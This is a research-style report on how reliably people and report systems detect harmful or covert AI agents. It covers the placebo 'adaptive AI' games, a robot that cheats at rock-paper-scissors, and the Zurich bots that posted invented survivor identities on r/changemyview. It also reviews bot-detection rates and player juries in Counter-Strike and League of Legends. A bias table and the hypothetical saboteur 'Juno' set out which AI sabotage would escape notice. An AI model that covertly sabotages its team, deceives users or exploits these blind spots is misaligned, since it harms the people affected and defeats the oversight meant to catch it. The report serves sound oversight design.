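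In the first experiment, 21 students played two 20-minute sessions. The researchers told them that one session had "adaptive AI", which would adjust the world to their performance, and that the other did not. Both sessions actually had the same settings. After each session, the students filled in a questionnaire about immersion, or how absorbed they had been in the game. They scored 119.9 on average for the supposedly adaptive session and 111.9 for the other (p = 0.011). The order of the sessions made no significant difference.

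The students' explanations are more revealing than their scores. Eleven said the adaptive session was harder, ten said it was easier, and nobody said the two were equally hard. Some thought the AI had put useful objects nearby. Another student had not chased a spider on the first night, and when three spiders attacked on the second, the student thought the AI had learned from the earlier encounter. One beginner complained that "this AI produced monsters that then killed me".

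That student was right that the game was too hard for a beginner, but blamed an AI that did not exist. The helpline clients who mistook overworked counsellors for machines may have made a similar error. Either complaint could still be useful to whoever runs the service if they looked into the problem and ignored the claim that an AI caused it.

Students who compare two sessions may look for differences because they think the researcher expects some. Denisova and Cairns therefore ran a second experiment in which 40 students played only one session each, and only half heard about the adaptive AI. As in the first experiment, those who heard about it reported more immersion (124.2 compared with 116.0, p = 0.019), a difference of almost 0.8 standard deviations.

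The description also made them much more likely to agree that the game's behaviour changed when they were doing too well or too badly (3.2 compared with 1.9 on a five-point scale). But the two groups gave similar answers about whether the game had failed to respond sensibly to their actions (1.9 and 2.15).

The second experiment did not entirely remove the pressure to please the researcher, because the students who heard about adaptive AI could still guess what the researcher hoped for. Its enjoyment results are also unusable, because Denisova and Cairns write that this group enjoyed the game more, but the averages they give show the opposite (4.25 compared with 4.60).

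The random world also made the false claim unusually hard to disprove. Denisova and Cairns (2019) later noted that players may be unable to tell from experience whether a complex adaptation is present. Players may have the same difficulty with many agents in team games. If a company announced that Juno "adapts its role to the team", a player who saw Juno leave the flag unguarded might assume that it was adapting.

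Denisova and Cairns tested only a description that made the game sound better. A worrying description may have the opposite effect. The French players' false reports of cheating hint at this, but that experiment had no unwarned comparison group.

### Cheating that costs the observer

In *Evidence that Robots Trigger a Cheating Detector in Humans* (Litoiu, Ullman and colleagues, 2015), people played rock-paper-scissors against a humanoid robot. The robot sometimes cheated by changing its gesture after seeing the person's. Depending on the group, it cheated to win, to lose, or to turn a win or a loss into a tie.

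The robot visibly moved its hand in every version, so people should have had about the same chance of seeing it. But they were more likely to report the change when it turned the robot's loss into a win. They also protested more in that version and rated the robot less fair and less honest. Litoiu and colleagues took this as evidence that people are especially sensitive to cheating at their expense, and that a robot can trigger this reaction.

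Another explanation is that people who benefited also noticed the change but did not think it worth mentioning. A robot that throws away a winning position may seem to be broken or joking. The difference between not noticing and not reporting matters to psychologists, but in either case, someone who relies on reports is less likely to learn of misbehaviour that helps the observer.

Of the five experiments, this one is the closest to a test of harm detection, because the robot actually misbehaved and people described what it had done. But the robot was the only suspect, it was standing in front of them, and the game had only three possible moves. Juno's teammates would have to notice a late arrival during a firefight and decide which of four people was responsible for the loss. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how many of Juno's victims would notice, though it gives some reason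 to expect more complaints from them than from the opponents who benefited.

### Winners and losers with the same chess partner

Winning may also make an AI teammate seem better. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) recruited 21 members of a chess club to play "hand-and-brain" chess, in which one partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the other chooses a move with a piece of that type. Before each turn, the players decided which role to take, and an AI took the other.

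The AI was Maia, a chess program trained to predict human moves, including mistakes. It always played at a rating of 1500, about the level of an intermediate club player. The players knew their partner was an AI but not how strong it was. Each played one full game against a computer opponent matched as closely as possible to their own rating. Thirteen won, four lost and four drew.

Afterwards, they rated the partnership on scales from 0 to 6. Winners rated alignment, meaning how well the AI's play fitted their own strategy, at 3.29 on average, and the other eight players rated it at 2.53. For trust, the averages were 3.36 and 2.44. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.056 and 0.117), nor was the difference in satisfaction. Winners rated the team's cohesion significantly higher (2.82 compared with 1.94, p = 0.025), but this difference would not be significant after a strict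 correction for testing four scales.

Even if the differences are real, they may not show a bias. The players' ratings ranged from 400 to 2200. The AI was far stronger than the opponent of a player rated 400 and probably helped a great deal, but it was far weaker than the opponent of a player rated 2200 and could easily have lost them the game. Players who won may have rated the AI more highly because it really was a better partner for them. The statistical comparison accounted only for the result, not the player's strength, so it can't separate this explanation from the tendency to judge a partner by the outcome.

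A cleaner test would keep the AI's play the same and let chance decide the result, for example by randomly assigning teams a weak or strong opponent. If winners still rated the AI more highly, the result itself would be influencing their ratings.

The interviews provide better evidence of how easily people misread an AI's mistakes. One player became convinced that the AI was making worse moves on purpose as the game went on. Another could not reconcile its good moves with its terrible ones and concluded that it sometimes chose to play badly. Both were wrong to think the AI was sabotaging the game, and nobody had suggested to them that it might be. Maia plays unevenly because it imitates people, who also play unevenly.

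Other players gave the same program the benefit of the doubt. One wondered whether a puzzling choice had "some deeper reasoning I didn't think about". Another had no time to check the AI's moves and kept relying on it because they thought it might see further ahead. An AI that really was sabotaging the game could exploit this attitude, particularly with weaker players, who expected the AI to play better than they did.

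To learn more about the AI, one chess player picked turns where the right move seemed obvious and watched whether it would rescue a threatened piece. John Wiese had tested opponents similarly in the first BotPrize contest, but he wanted to know whether they were human, while the chess player was testing competence. Such tests can expose a weak partner, though a deliberate saboteur could pass them by playing well whenever the right move was obvious.

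### A partner whose play makes sense

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which each player can see everyone's cards except their own. The team has a limited number of hints to help everybody play their cards in the right order. A good player therefore has to work out why a teammate gave one hint rather than another. Groups of regular players develop conventions, such as treating a hint about a newly drawn card as a request to play it.

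Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, had people play with two kinds of AI partner without telling them which was which. One followed rules a programmer wrote. The other had learned by playing a very large number of games, with a training method meant to stop it from developing conventions that human partners could not follow.

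Teams got similar scores with the two partners, with no statistically significant difference. But people clearly preferred the rule-based partner and rated it better on nearly every measure, including trust and teamwork. They generally viewed the learned one negatively.

Familiarity is a plausible explanation, because hints that follow recognisable rules are easier to interpret, but the experiment doesn't prove it, since the two partners differed in many ways. A direct test would be to teach some players the learned agent's habits beforehand and see whether they then like it better.

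Whether the preference is a bias depends on why people play the game. If they play for a high score, they judged the learned partner too harshly. If they play for fun, their complaints were accurate, because a baffling partner made the game less enjoyable in a way that final scores don't measure.

A larger follow-up supports the finding that scores are a poor guide to preferences. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, measured several properties of Hanabi agents without human players, then had 241 people play with the agents. The team's final score predicted people's preferences less well than more obscure measures, such as how varied an agent's actions were and how well it played with other AIs.

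### How researchers measure cooperation now

Most of these studies used their own mix of questions, which makes their results hard to compare. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed two standard questionnaires and tested them in three studies with 409 people in total. One study used Hanabi with human, rule-based and learned partners. The other two used a language model and a decision-support system.

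The Perceived Cooperativity Scale measures how people perceive a partner's conduct in a single activity. Its questions are based on eight qualities of a good partner, such as being reliable, making its intentions visible, knowing its own limits and responding to direction. The Teaming Perception Scale measures whether people feel that they and the AI have become a team. It covers their sense of the team as a whole, their own contribution and the AI's support, and is most useful when they work with the same partner repeatedly. In the three studies, both scales distinguished between better and worse partners.

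These questions are more specific than a question about satisfaction. Someone who could not name Juno as the cause of a defeat might still rate it as unreliable or unresponsive. The questions also have matching versions for human partners, so an experimenter could label the same program as a human or an AI, as Ong did, and measure how much the label alone changes the ratings.

But Attig and colleagues designed the scales to measure how cooperation feels to the person, not what it achieves, so an evaluator would also need to measure how good the team's decisions are.

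### What these biases could hide

None of the five experiments had participants judge who was responsible when a harmful agent was among several innocent players, so the table is an inference from their results. Its rows on outcome and familiarity are the least certain.

| Bias | Misbehaviour it could hide | Innocent behaviour it could condemn |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Sabotage by a bot that people take for a human | Ordinary mistakes by a known AI |
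| Expectation | A fault that looks like an advertised feature | Bad luck in a game that supposedly has a clever AI |
| Self-interest | Cheating that helps the observer | A fair but surprising move that beats the observer |
| Outcome | Poor or dishonest play on a winning team | Good play on a losing team |
| Familiarity | Harmful play that follows normal conventions | Effective play that people do not understand |

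Teammates would find it hardest to catch an agent that passes as human, plays conventionally and cheats to help their team win. They would have little reason to look closely or complain. Opponents would have plenty of reason to, but people also accuse opponents who are just good, as the BotPrize judges did when they suspected skilled humans of being bots. An overseer would hear about the cheating mainly from the losing side, along with complaints about fair defeats.

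Users would be most likely to complain unfairly about a known AI that plays well in an unfamiliar way on a losing team. Juno fits only part of this description. Its team loses, which should make people look for someone to blame. But everyone except Marta thinks Juno is human, and its mistakes are familiar ones, so people can easily blame Raj instead.

Announcing that Juno is an AI would probably produce more complaints about it, but not necessarily more accurate ones. As an invented example, suppose players flag 50% of harmful teammates and 16% of harmless ones when they think the teammate is human (a d′ of about 1). If the AI label lowers their threshold for complaining by half a standard deviation and changes nothing else, they will flag 69% of harmful AIs and 31% of harmless ones. A harmless AI would then draw almost twice as many complaints as an equally harmless teammate whom players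 took for human.

To allow for this, the company could compare complaints about Juno with complaints about other known bots rather than about human players. It could also compare matches with the same result, so that Juno does not look bad merely for being on losing teams. But if Juno is causing the losses, looking only at lost matches removes part of the evidence against it, so the company would also need to compare how often teams lose with Juno and with other bots in its place.

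## Covert AI accounts on Reddit's r/changemyview

Members of r/changemyview did not learn that some of its accounts were AI until those accounts had stopped posting, and almost all the known complaints came after members found out.

The Reddit forum r/changemyview has about 3.8 million members. People post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their mind. The rules forbid undisclosed AI-written comments. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly broke that rule to test how persuasive language models are when people don't know they are arguing with one. They told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March, and the moderators told the members on 26 April.

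### What the accounts did

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a draft by the researchers, describes how their software assigned each suitable post at random to one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, the models were given only the post. For personalised replies, they were also given a guess at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The remaining replies came from a model trained on past comments that had earned deltas. For each reply, the software produced 16 candidates, a model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and the winner was posted after a delay of at least ten minutes. A researcher checked each comment for harmful content before it was posted.

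The team started with 34 accounts, as Ho (2025) reported in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. Within two weeks Reddit had "shadow-banned" 21 of them, which hid their posts from everyone else, while the other 13 remained active. The moderators put the total at about 1,700 comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed an archive released by the moderators, with 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. At least 20 of those accounts were among the 21 banned, so members may never have seen some of these comments.

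Several accounts invented identities or experiences. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quoted a comment from an account posing as a male survivor of statutory rape, who said he was 15 at the time. Another account criticised the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Jaidka and Ahmed found first-person claims to an identity or experience in 43% of the comments, though these included milder claims, such as working in tech. They classified the comments with a language model and found no systematic errors in a sample of 100.

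### Did anyone suspect?

According to the draft, users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". The researchers took this as confirmation that people struggle to tell AI writing from human writing.

At least one ordinary member, Logan MacGregor, kept running into one of the accounts and concluded that it was a bot, according to his interview in Community Signal's *University of Zurich Researchers Conducted an AI Persuasion Experiment*. He thought a foreign government was behind it, although the comments made little sense as propaganda. He didn't report the account and later felt bad about that. MacGregor had just become a moderator when the researchers came forward, and he told the story after learning the truth, so he may remember his suspicion as firmer than it was. Still, the draft's statement could be literally true even if many other members had similar doubts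 and kept quiet.

The researchers could read public replies to their comments, but they couldn't tell who had doubts and didn't reply, or who left the forum. The draft describes no systematic search for suspicion. It also leaves out every post that later disappeared, which reduced the sample from 1,061 posts to 478. Members had little chance to become suspicious of the 21 banned accounts, which MacGregor says Reddit's filters stopped. The 13 accounts that lasted had therefore already got past those filters.

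Members also had few chances to question the accounts. The archived comments are spread over 1,515 threads, so an account seldom posted twice in the same discussion. The students who caught AI impostors in DoppelBot relied partly on asking questions, which takes some back-and-forth.

Even if members had voiced their doubts, the moderators might have struggled to use them. The researchers estimated that their accounts posted 10 to 15 times a day in a forum that gets about 7,000 posts a day, or roughly 0.2% of the total. If these were the only AI comments, and members flagged 16.9% of them and 1% of human comments, like the most cautious of the invented observers described earlier, only about 3% of their accusations would be right. The moderators had recruited MacGregor because reports were already piling up, so he doubted that they would have had time to sort through these accusations.

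The comments did contain clues. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 93% disagreed with or corrected the other person and 75% cited an outside source. Earlier studies of human-written counterarguments on the forum found that most made no appeal to authority. The comparison is rough because the human comments came from different threads. But many people post there hoping for a rebuttal full of references, so the citations may have made an account look like a conscientious member.

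### Studies that counted false alarms

The Zurich draft gives no false-alarm rate, but several controlled studies do.

*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, by La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), describes the experiment most like a real social network. It used data from 225 people recruited to spend at least half an hour a day for five days on a purpose-built network, though only 86 took an active part. The network also had 80 bots promoting views on four topics, including a wealth tax and the safety of genetically modified food. The bots' software had learned by trial and error when to post, like, follow or stay inactive, so as to spread those views without triggering an automatic bot detector. Every day the participants listed accounts they suspected. They earned a bonus for accurate reports but never learned whether a report was right.

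By the end, participants had reported 42 of the 80 bots (52.5%) at least once and, judging by the published rates, 31 of the 86 active humans (36%). That gives a d′ of about 0.4 for the group. Because a single report was enough to count, most individuals must have caught far fewer bots. Participants made only five reports on the first day, all wrong, and their accuracy did not improve measurably after the second day.

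Several people often wrongly reported the same account as a bot. Bots made up 58% of accounts with at least one report and 67% of those with at least three, but only 61% of those with five or more. Participants who liked and followed more bots were better at identifying them, which fits MacGregor's experience of meeting the same account repeatedly.

People did somewhat better in an experiment reported in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025). The 1,265 participants rated political statements as true or false, read three replies and could then change their rating. For some of them, one reply came from a bot that gave accurate information in a style tailored to the reader. All participants knew that a bot might be present. Afterwards, 51% of those who had encountered a bot said they had, compared with 22%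 of those who had not.

People could recognise the bot without objecting to it. It moved people's beliefs closer to the truth, and 70% of those who had the bot chose to follow it at least once. Someone who identified it as a bot and followed it was correct about what it was and, at least by the study's measure of accuracy, right to follow it.

Two other studies tested people who were only reading. In *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025), 203 people compared real Reddit conversations with AI-written ones on the same topic. They identified the human conversation 61% of the time overall, and 56% of the time when Meta's Llama 3 had written the other one. Longer conversations were not reliably easier to judge. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) tested single posts, some of which an AI had rewritten. Readers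 spotted 43% of the rewritten posts and mistook 22% of the human posts for AI. They spotted 49% of the posts rewritten by Claude Sonnet 4.6 but 37% of those rewritten by Gemma3:4b, a much smaller model, so a more capable model's posts are not necessarily harder to detect.

| What people judged | AI called AI | Human called AI | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts on a test network, all reports pooled | 52.5% | 36% | 0.4 |
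| Whether a bot had been among the replies | 51% | 22% | 0.8 |
| Single LinkedIn posts | 43% | 22% | 0.6 |
| Two Reddit conversations side by side | Chose between them (61% right) | Chose between them | 0.4 |

The four tasks differ too much to compare closely, but people did better than chance in all of them and were far from reliable in any. All four studies also asked people about AI. Members of r/changemyview were not asked and would probably have noticed less, although they had months to notice and could look through an account's earlier comments.

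### How the comments went down

According to the draft, 18% of the personalised AI replies earned a delta, as did 17% of the generic ones and 9% of those from the model trained on successful comments, compared with about 3% of ordinary comments. The personalised replies earned deltas at a higher rate than 99% of the forum's regular commenters did. The AI accounts also collected more than 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's measure of reputation.

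These rates cover only the 478 posts that survived, and some members later asked how the researchers knew that the people the accounts had persuaded weren't bots themselves. Still, the accounts would have ranked among the forum's best contributors by deltas and karma. A delta records that a comment convinced someone, which an invented story can also do.

### Harm that people felt only after disclosure

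Members left about 1,500 comments under the moderators' announcement within two days. MacGregor described the mood as "collective outrage" and told Ho that he felt violated. Outside experts objected too. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, who asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose without that trust.

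Users became distressed and distrustful only when the deception was disclosed, months after it happened. Someone who discussed sexual violence with an account posing as a survivor had weighed made-up testimony as if it were real. They could not have complained at the time, because the comment would have bothered them only if they had known it was false.

One Retraction Watch reader replied that the source of a comment doesn't matter, since the words had their effect and everybody on the forum is pseudonymous anyway. That is reasonable for some of the comments, such as the draft's example of an argument about whether teachers of scarce subjects should earn more, because a reader can assess the reasoning without knowing who wrote it. But the reply is a poor defence of the comments that relied on personal experience, because a story of abuse is only evidence if it happened.

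Another reader thought the experiment had only broken a trust that was already misplaced. This view has some merit, because if the researchers had kept their secret, members would have avoided the distress but would have kept trusting accounts that posted lies.

Nobody has compared the quality of discussions with and without the accounts, so we don't know whether the forum got worse while they were active. The accounts may have improved it if its purpose is to supply good counterarguments, but the moderators insist that it exists for people to exchange views with other people, and by that standard every undisclosed AI comment made it slightly worse. Deception can also be wrong when it has very little effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot that covertly argued against its users' position moved their attitudes by only 0.034 standard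 deviations.

### The researchers' defence and the moderators' reply

The researchers argued that asking for consent would have ruined the experiment, because people may behave differently when they know somebody is trying to persuade them, and real manipulators don't disclose what they are doing. They also pointed out that they had read every comment before posting it, that their share of the forum's traffic was negligible, and that the university's ethics committee had reviewed the project. The university at first sided with them, calling the risks minimal and saying that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to their importance, although it gave the lead researcher a formal warning.

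The ethics committee's position was less favourable than the researchers implied. A university spokeswoman told Ho that the committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules. Its advice was not binding.

The moderators said they would have refused permission, and that publishing the results would encourage other researchers to experiment on their members. One moderator told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who approach them first, but that these researchers had been "actively manipulating members of the subreddit rather than simply observing data".

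The researchers' point about consent has some merit, since nobody can study unprompted suspicion among people who have just been told to expect bots. But they could have asked the moderators without alerting the members, and tested AI arguments without inventing a rape survivor. MacGregor thought the researchers meant well and had considered whether a comment might upset an individual, but had given little thought to how the experiment would affect the community.

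The researchers eventually apologised and agreed not to publish, and Reddit banned the remaining accounts. The complaints came too late to stop the deception, which had ended nearly six weeks before members heard of it. A satisfaction survey in February would probably not have revealed it. But the forum's rule against undisclosed AI had been in place throughout, so anyone running such accounts could have known what the community would object to without waiting for complaints.

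## Player reports and player juries in commercial games

Logan MacGregor suspected a Reddit account of being a bot but never reported it. Players of online games, by contrast, report one another in large numbers. Two researchers collected 1.46 million disciplinary cases from the team game *League of Legends* in April 2013, and those cases contained nearly 11 million reports.

Many of the reports came from people who had just lost a match. Game companies have tried to get reliable warnings from these reports by pooling them, using software to pick out the promising ones, and asking experienced players to act as a jury. Most of these systems assess players' conduct, so they test harm detection and attribution rather than identity detection.

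### When many weak judgments make a strong one

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 shows when a majority is more reliable than its members. It assumes that a group votes on a question with one right and one wrong answer, that every voter has the same probability p of being right, and that the votes are independent. Adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right if p is above one half, with the probability approaching certainty as the group grows, and less likely to be right if p is below one half.

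With eleven voters, the majority is right if at least six of them are. The chance that exactly k are right is

C(11, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(11 − k)

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of eleven. Adding this up for k from 6 to 11 gives about 75% if each voter is right 60% of the time, and about 25% if each is right 40% of the time. With 101 voters, the figures are about 98% and 2%.

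A juror's chance of being right, p, may be high for innocent players and low for guilty ones. For example, hypothetical jurors who vote to convict 40% of guilty players and 10% of innocent ones can tell the two groups apart fairly well (d′ is about 1). But because each juror is wrong about most guilty players, a majority vote of eleven jurors catches fewer of them than one juror alone.

| Who decides | Culprits convicted | Innocents convicted |
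|---|---|---|
| One juror | 40% | 10% |
| Eleven jurors, six votes needed | 25% | 0.03% |
| Eleven jurors, four votes needed | 70% | 2% |
| Eleven jurors, three votes needed | 88% | 9% |

Majority rule makes a jury even more reluctant to convict than its individual jurors are. A jury that convicted on four votes would do much better than any single juror, so a company that looks only at majority verdicts may be losing useful information.

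Pooling votes also works much less well if voters make the same mistakes. Suppose voters are right 75% of the time in three-quarters of cases, but only 15% of the time in the rest, where something misleads almost everyone. Each voter would be right 60% of the time overall. A majority of eleven would be right about 72% of the time, and even a million voters could not do better than 75%. Owen and his teammates might be in this position if they all looked at the same scoreboard and saw Raj at the bottom.

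### Crowd workers and fake profiles

*Social Turing Tests* (Wang, Mohanlal and colleagues, 2012) measured how much pooling people's judgments helps in spotting fake social media profiles. The task is closer to detecting identity than detecting harm, but the researchers had good evidence of which profiles were fake. Game companies rarely have such evidence about the players they suspect.

The profiles came from Facebook and from Renren, then the largest social network in China. The judges were 1,059 paid crowd workers in China, India and the US, 84 computer scientists chosen as experts, and 198 American undergraduates. Each person saw roughly equal numbers of real and fake profiles. The researchers counted a profile as fake if at least half of the people who judged it voted that it was.

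| Profiles | Judges | Fakes missed | Real profiles called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renren | Experts | 3% | 0% |
| Renren | Crowd workers | 63% | 0% |
| Facebook, US | Experts | 9.4% | 0% |
| Facebook, US | Students | 6.25% | 2% |
| Facebook, US | Crowd workers | 18.7% | 2% |
| Facebook, India | Experts | 16% | 0% |
| Facebook, India | Crowd workers | 50% | 0% |

Pooling votes nearly eliminated false alarms, but the Chinese workers still missed 63 of the 100 fakes, even with about 20 votes on each profile. More votes would not have helped. When Wang and colleagues simulated adding votes one at a time, misses stayed level for the American workers and rose slightly for the Chinese and Indian workers. As with the cautious jurors in the first table, individual workers were more likely to accept a fake than to reject a real profile, and majority rule reinforced that tendency.

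Dropping the weaker judges seemed to help a great deal. When Wang and colleagues kept only workers who had been right at least 70% of the time, each of the three groups missed at most 10% of the fakes. But they used the same answers to choose the workers and to measure the improvement, so some of the improvement must be luck. Each Chinese worker judged only ten profiles, and 75 of the 418 scored 90% or more. If all 418 had been equally good, with an accuracy of 65% (about the group's median), around 36 would have scored that high by chance. So some workers probably were better than others, but a new test would probably have shown a smaller improvement.

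Wang and colleagues also simulated a two-stage system. Five workers voted on each profile, and if between 20% and 50% called it fake, it went to two workers whose past accuracy was above 90%. The threshold for a second look was low, as it was for the radiologists who reread suspicious X-rays. The system averaged six votes per profile and kept false positives and false negatives each below 1%.

That figure is probably too optimistic. The simulation based each worker's chance of being right on their overall record, which apparently treats their mistakes as independent. In the real data, some fakes fooled most of the workers, which is why extra votes had not helped.

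### How Counter-Strike's player jury worked

For about ten years, the games company Valve had experienced players judge suspected cheaters in the team shooter *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*. It called the system Overwatch (Blizzard's game of the same name is unrelated). According to the game's wiki on Fandom, an automated coordinator went through players' reports, chose a match and sent a recording to a group of jurors. They watched eight rounds from the suspect's point of view, with every player's name replaced and no chat. They could convict on four charges:

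- help with aiming
- help with seeing, such as software that shows enemies through walls
- other outside software
- griefing, which included hurting teammates and deliberately losing

For each charge, a juror chose between "Insufficient Evidence" and "Evident Beyond a Reasonable Doubt". Cheating led to a permanent ban, and griefing led to a ban of several weeks.

This arrangement removed some of the biases that affect people in the match, because the jurors had not just lost to the suspect and were not supposed to know who the suspect was. But they saw less of the match than its players had. Juno could in principle have faced the griefing charge, but eight rounds from Juno's point of view would show a player arriving late and collecting unnecessary ammunition. A beginner might do the same, so a careful juror would probably acquit.

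According to Edgegap's *Anti Cheat Deep Dive*, which summarises a 2018 talk by the Valve programmer John McDonald, Valve combined the votes in a statistical model rather than simply counting them, and required about 99.8% confidence for a verdict. The model was "naive Bayes", which treats each vote as a separate piece of evidence.

Suppose jurors vote to convict 70% of cheaters and 20% of honest players. Each guilty vote then multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. If one suspect in five is a cheater, the odds start at 1 to 4, and six guilty votes raise them to about 460 to 1, a 99.8% probability of guilt. But if all six jurors reacted to the same misleading moment in the recording, their votes might be no stronger evidence than a single vote. The probability of guilt would then be about 47%, although the model's estimate would still be 99.8%.

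### Adding a machine to choose the cases

McDonald's talk was mainly about VACNet, a neural network that Valve had trained on the jury's past verdicts. For every shot a player fired, the network received the weapon, the result, the distance to the target if the shot hit, and the movement of the player's aim from half a second before the shot to a quarter of a second after. It used 140 such shots to estimate the probability that a jury would convict. PC Gamer's *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters* reported that Valve had about 600,000 matches to check every day.

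VACNet could not ban anyone at the time. It sent suspects to the same jury that judged the cases from player reports, which allows a comparison:

| Who sent the case | Share of cases ending in conviction | Cases needed for 100 convictions |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 15–30% | 333–667 |
| VACNet | 80–95% | 105–125 |

The players' rate varied with factors like spring break and whether the game was on sale. Even 15% could be a useful signal. If 2% of players cheated, for example, a reported player whose case reached the jury would be more than seven times as likely to be convicted as the average player. Part of that difference would come from how the coordinator chose among the reports.

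The comparison is somewhat unfair to the players. VACNet was trained to predict jurors' verdicts, so a high conviction rate shows that it agreed with them, not that they were right. It also looked only for automatic aiming, which leaves evidence in every shot, while players could report anything. McDonald told the audience that "subtle" cheats remained hard to catch. Because jurors convicted only when they were sure, they must have acquitted some cheaters.

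The hit rate is unknown because neither conviction rate accounts for cheaters who escaped both systems. In the summary of his talk, McDonald (2018) wrote that some types of cheat had become a hundred times rarer. This suggests the combined system caught or deterred a large share of that cheating, though the figure is Valve's own.

VACNet could check every match, but only for patterns like those in its training data. Players could report a new cheat as soon as they saw one, and if jurors convicted, Valve could add the verdict to the training data. Without player reports, the jury would have seen only the kinds of behaviour that VACNet already flagged. Valve left the final decision to people because a wrong permanent ban would do serious harm.

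Some jurors may have been programs, though. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Teenager identifies over 14,000 CS:GO cheaters with homebrewed AI* describes a home-made program that reviewed 14,782 Overwatch cases, of which 14,515 reportedly ended in a ban. The outlet found this 98% rate puzzling, and it is higher than even VACNet's usual rate. If many jurors had used the same program, their votes would have been a single judgment counted many times.

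### The League of Legends Tribunal

Riot Games, the company behind *League of Legends*, introduced its own jury, the Tribunal, in 2011. Its jurors had to answer a vaguer question than Valve's did. Blackburn and Kwak (2014) point out in *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games* that someone who keeps dying may be helping the enemy on purpose or may just be bad at the game.

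A case opened only after players had reported somebody hundreds of times over dozens of matches. Riot then randomly selected up to five of those matches for the case. Jurors saw each match's result, scoreboard and full chat, along with the comments submitted with the reports, but not the players' names. According to *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games* (2015), about 100 to 150 people voted on each case, and the majority decided.

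Looking at reports across several matches is a good way to separate a persistent problem from one bad game. It also makes the reports more independent. Teammates may all blame one player for the same defeat, but people in other matches don't know about it. If different groups keep reporting the same player, that player is more likely to be the problem.

Even very weak judgments can add up in this way. Suppose a harmless teammate gets reported in 5% of matches and Juno in 10% (a d′ of only 0.36). A report from one match would be weak evidence. But over 400 matches, Juno would average 40 reports and a harmless teammate 20, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The company would still need to compare Juno with harmless players of similar skill, because people also report beginners.

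According to Blackburn and Kwak, most reported matches end in defeat for the reporter's team, and people who lose tend to look for somebody else to blame. Players could report an "unskilled player" in *League of Legends*, but they knew that nobody got punished for that, so some may have chosen a punishable offence such as "intentional feeding" (dying on purpose) instead. The Tribunal left out reports of lack of skill, refusal to communicate and leaving the match, so its jurors judged misconduct rather than every kind of harm to a team.

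To find out what the jurors relied on, Blackburn and Kwak trained software to predict their verdicts from scores, reports and chat. Given one punished and one pardoned player, the software would rank the punished one as more likely guilty about 80% of the time. The best predictor was how negative the accused player's own messages were, followed by how many teammates reported that player for verbal abuse. An earlier analysis found that players with the best ratios of kills and assists to deaths were about as likely to be punished as those with the worst.

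The jurors therefore seem to have judged players' manners more than their play, which is reasonable given that many of the reports were about abusive language. A rude agent like the contrarian ones in the group chats would have given them plenty of evidence. Juno says nothing offensive, so they would have had to judge it by its play, which is much harder to interpret.

Riot recorded whether each verdict had a majority, a strong majority or an overwhelming majority. The software predicted overwhelming verdicts best, which would make sense if those cases were the clearest. But agreement among jurors does not prove that they were right, since they may all have misread the same evidence. To check their verdicts, Riot's staff would have to judge a sample of the cases without knowing what the jury decided. Riot also gave jurors an accuracy score, and if this measured agreement with the final verdict,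 it would have rewarded them for guessing what other jurors would say.

The Tribunal, which Riot eventually closed, had a serious drawback as an early warning because a player could spoil dozens of matches before a case opened. Blackburn and Kwak also thought it took a tremendous amount of time and effort. They proposed letting software handle the clear cases and leaving borderline ones to people.

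### Revenge, coordinated reports and silence

Some players file reports they know to be false. They might report a teammate who criticised them or an opponent who beat them. *Dota 2* automatically muted people after enough reports, and players complained that others were using reports to harass innocent people. Automatic penalties make this easy because nobody checks whether the accusation is true.

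Coordinated reports are harder to deal with because they make one grudge look like agreement among many people. Wozniak's *Cheater Ring in CS:GO Kept Itself Safe for Years While Banning Others* recounts a cheater's claim that groups of cheaters filed mass reports against people they disliked and protected their friends when they served as jurors. Valve's jury was supposed to catch false reports, but it could not do so reliably if the people filing them also served on it. A company could reduce the problem by counting reports from a group of friends as one and giving less weight to people whose earlier reports had proved false.

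People can also accuse the same innocent player without coordinating. Dexerto's *Overwatch 2 document reveals critical issues with game's ban system* says that people who play unpopular characters often receive false bans. Their teammates may believe that an unusual choice is sabotage, much as the Hanabi players disliked a capable partner whose hints they did not understand. An agent that plays well in an unfamiliar way could attract similar complaints in every match, so pooling reports from many matches would not correct the mistake.

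Unreported behavior also distorts the totals. Blackburn and Kwak found that opponents reported abusive language much more readily than deliberate dying. They suggest this is because anyone in the match can be a target of abuse, while a player who dies on purpose helps the other side win. Opponents may notice the sabotage but see no reason to complain, like the people who gained from the robot's cheating.

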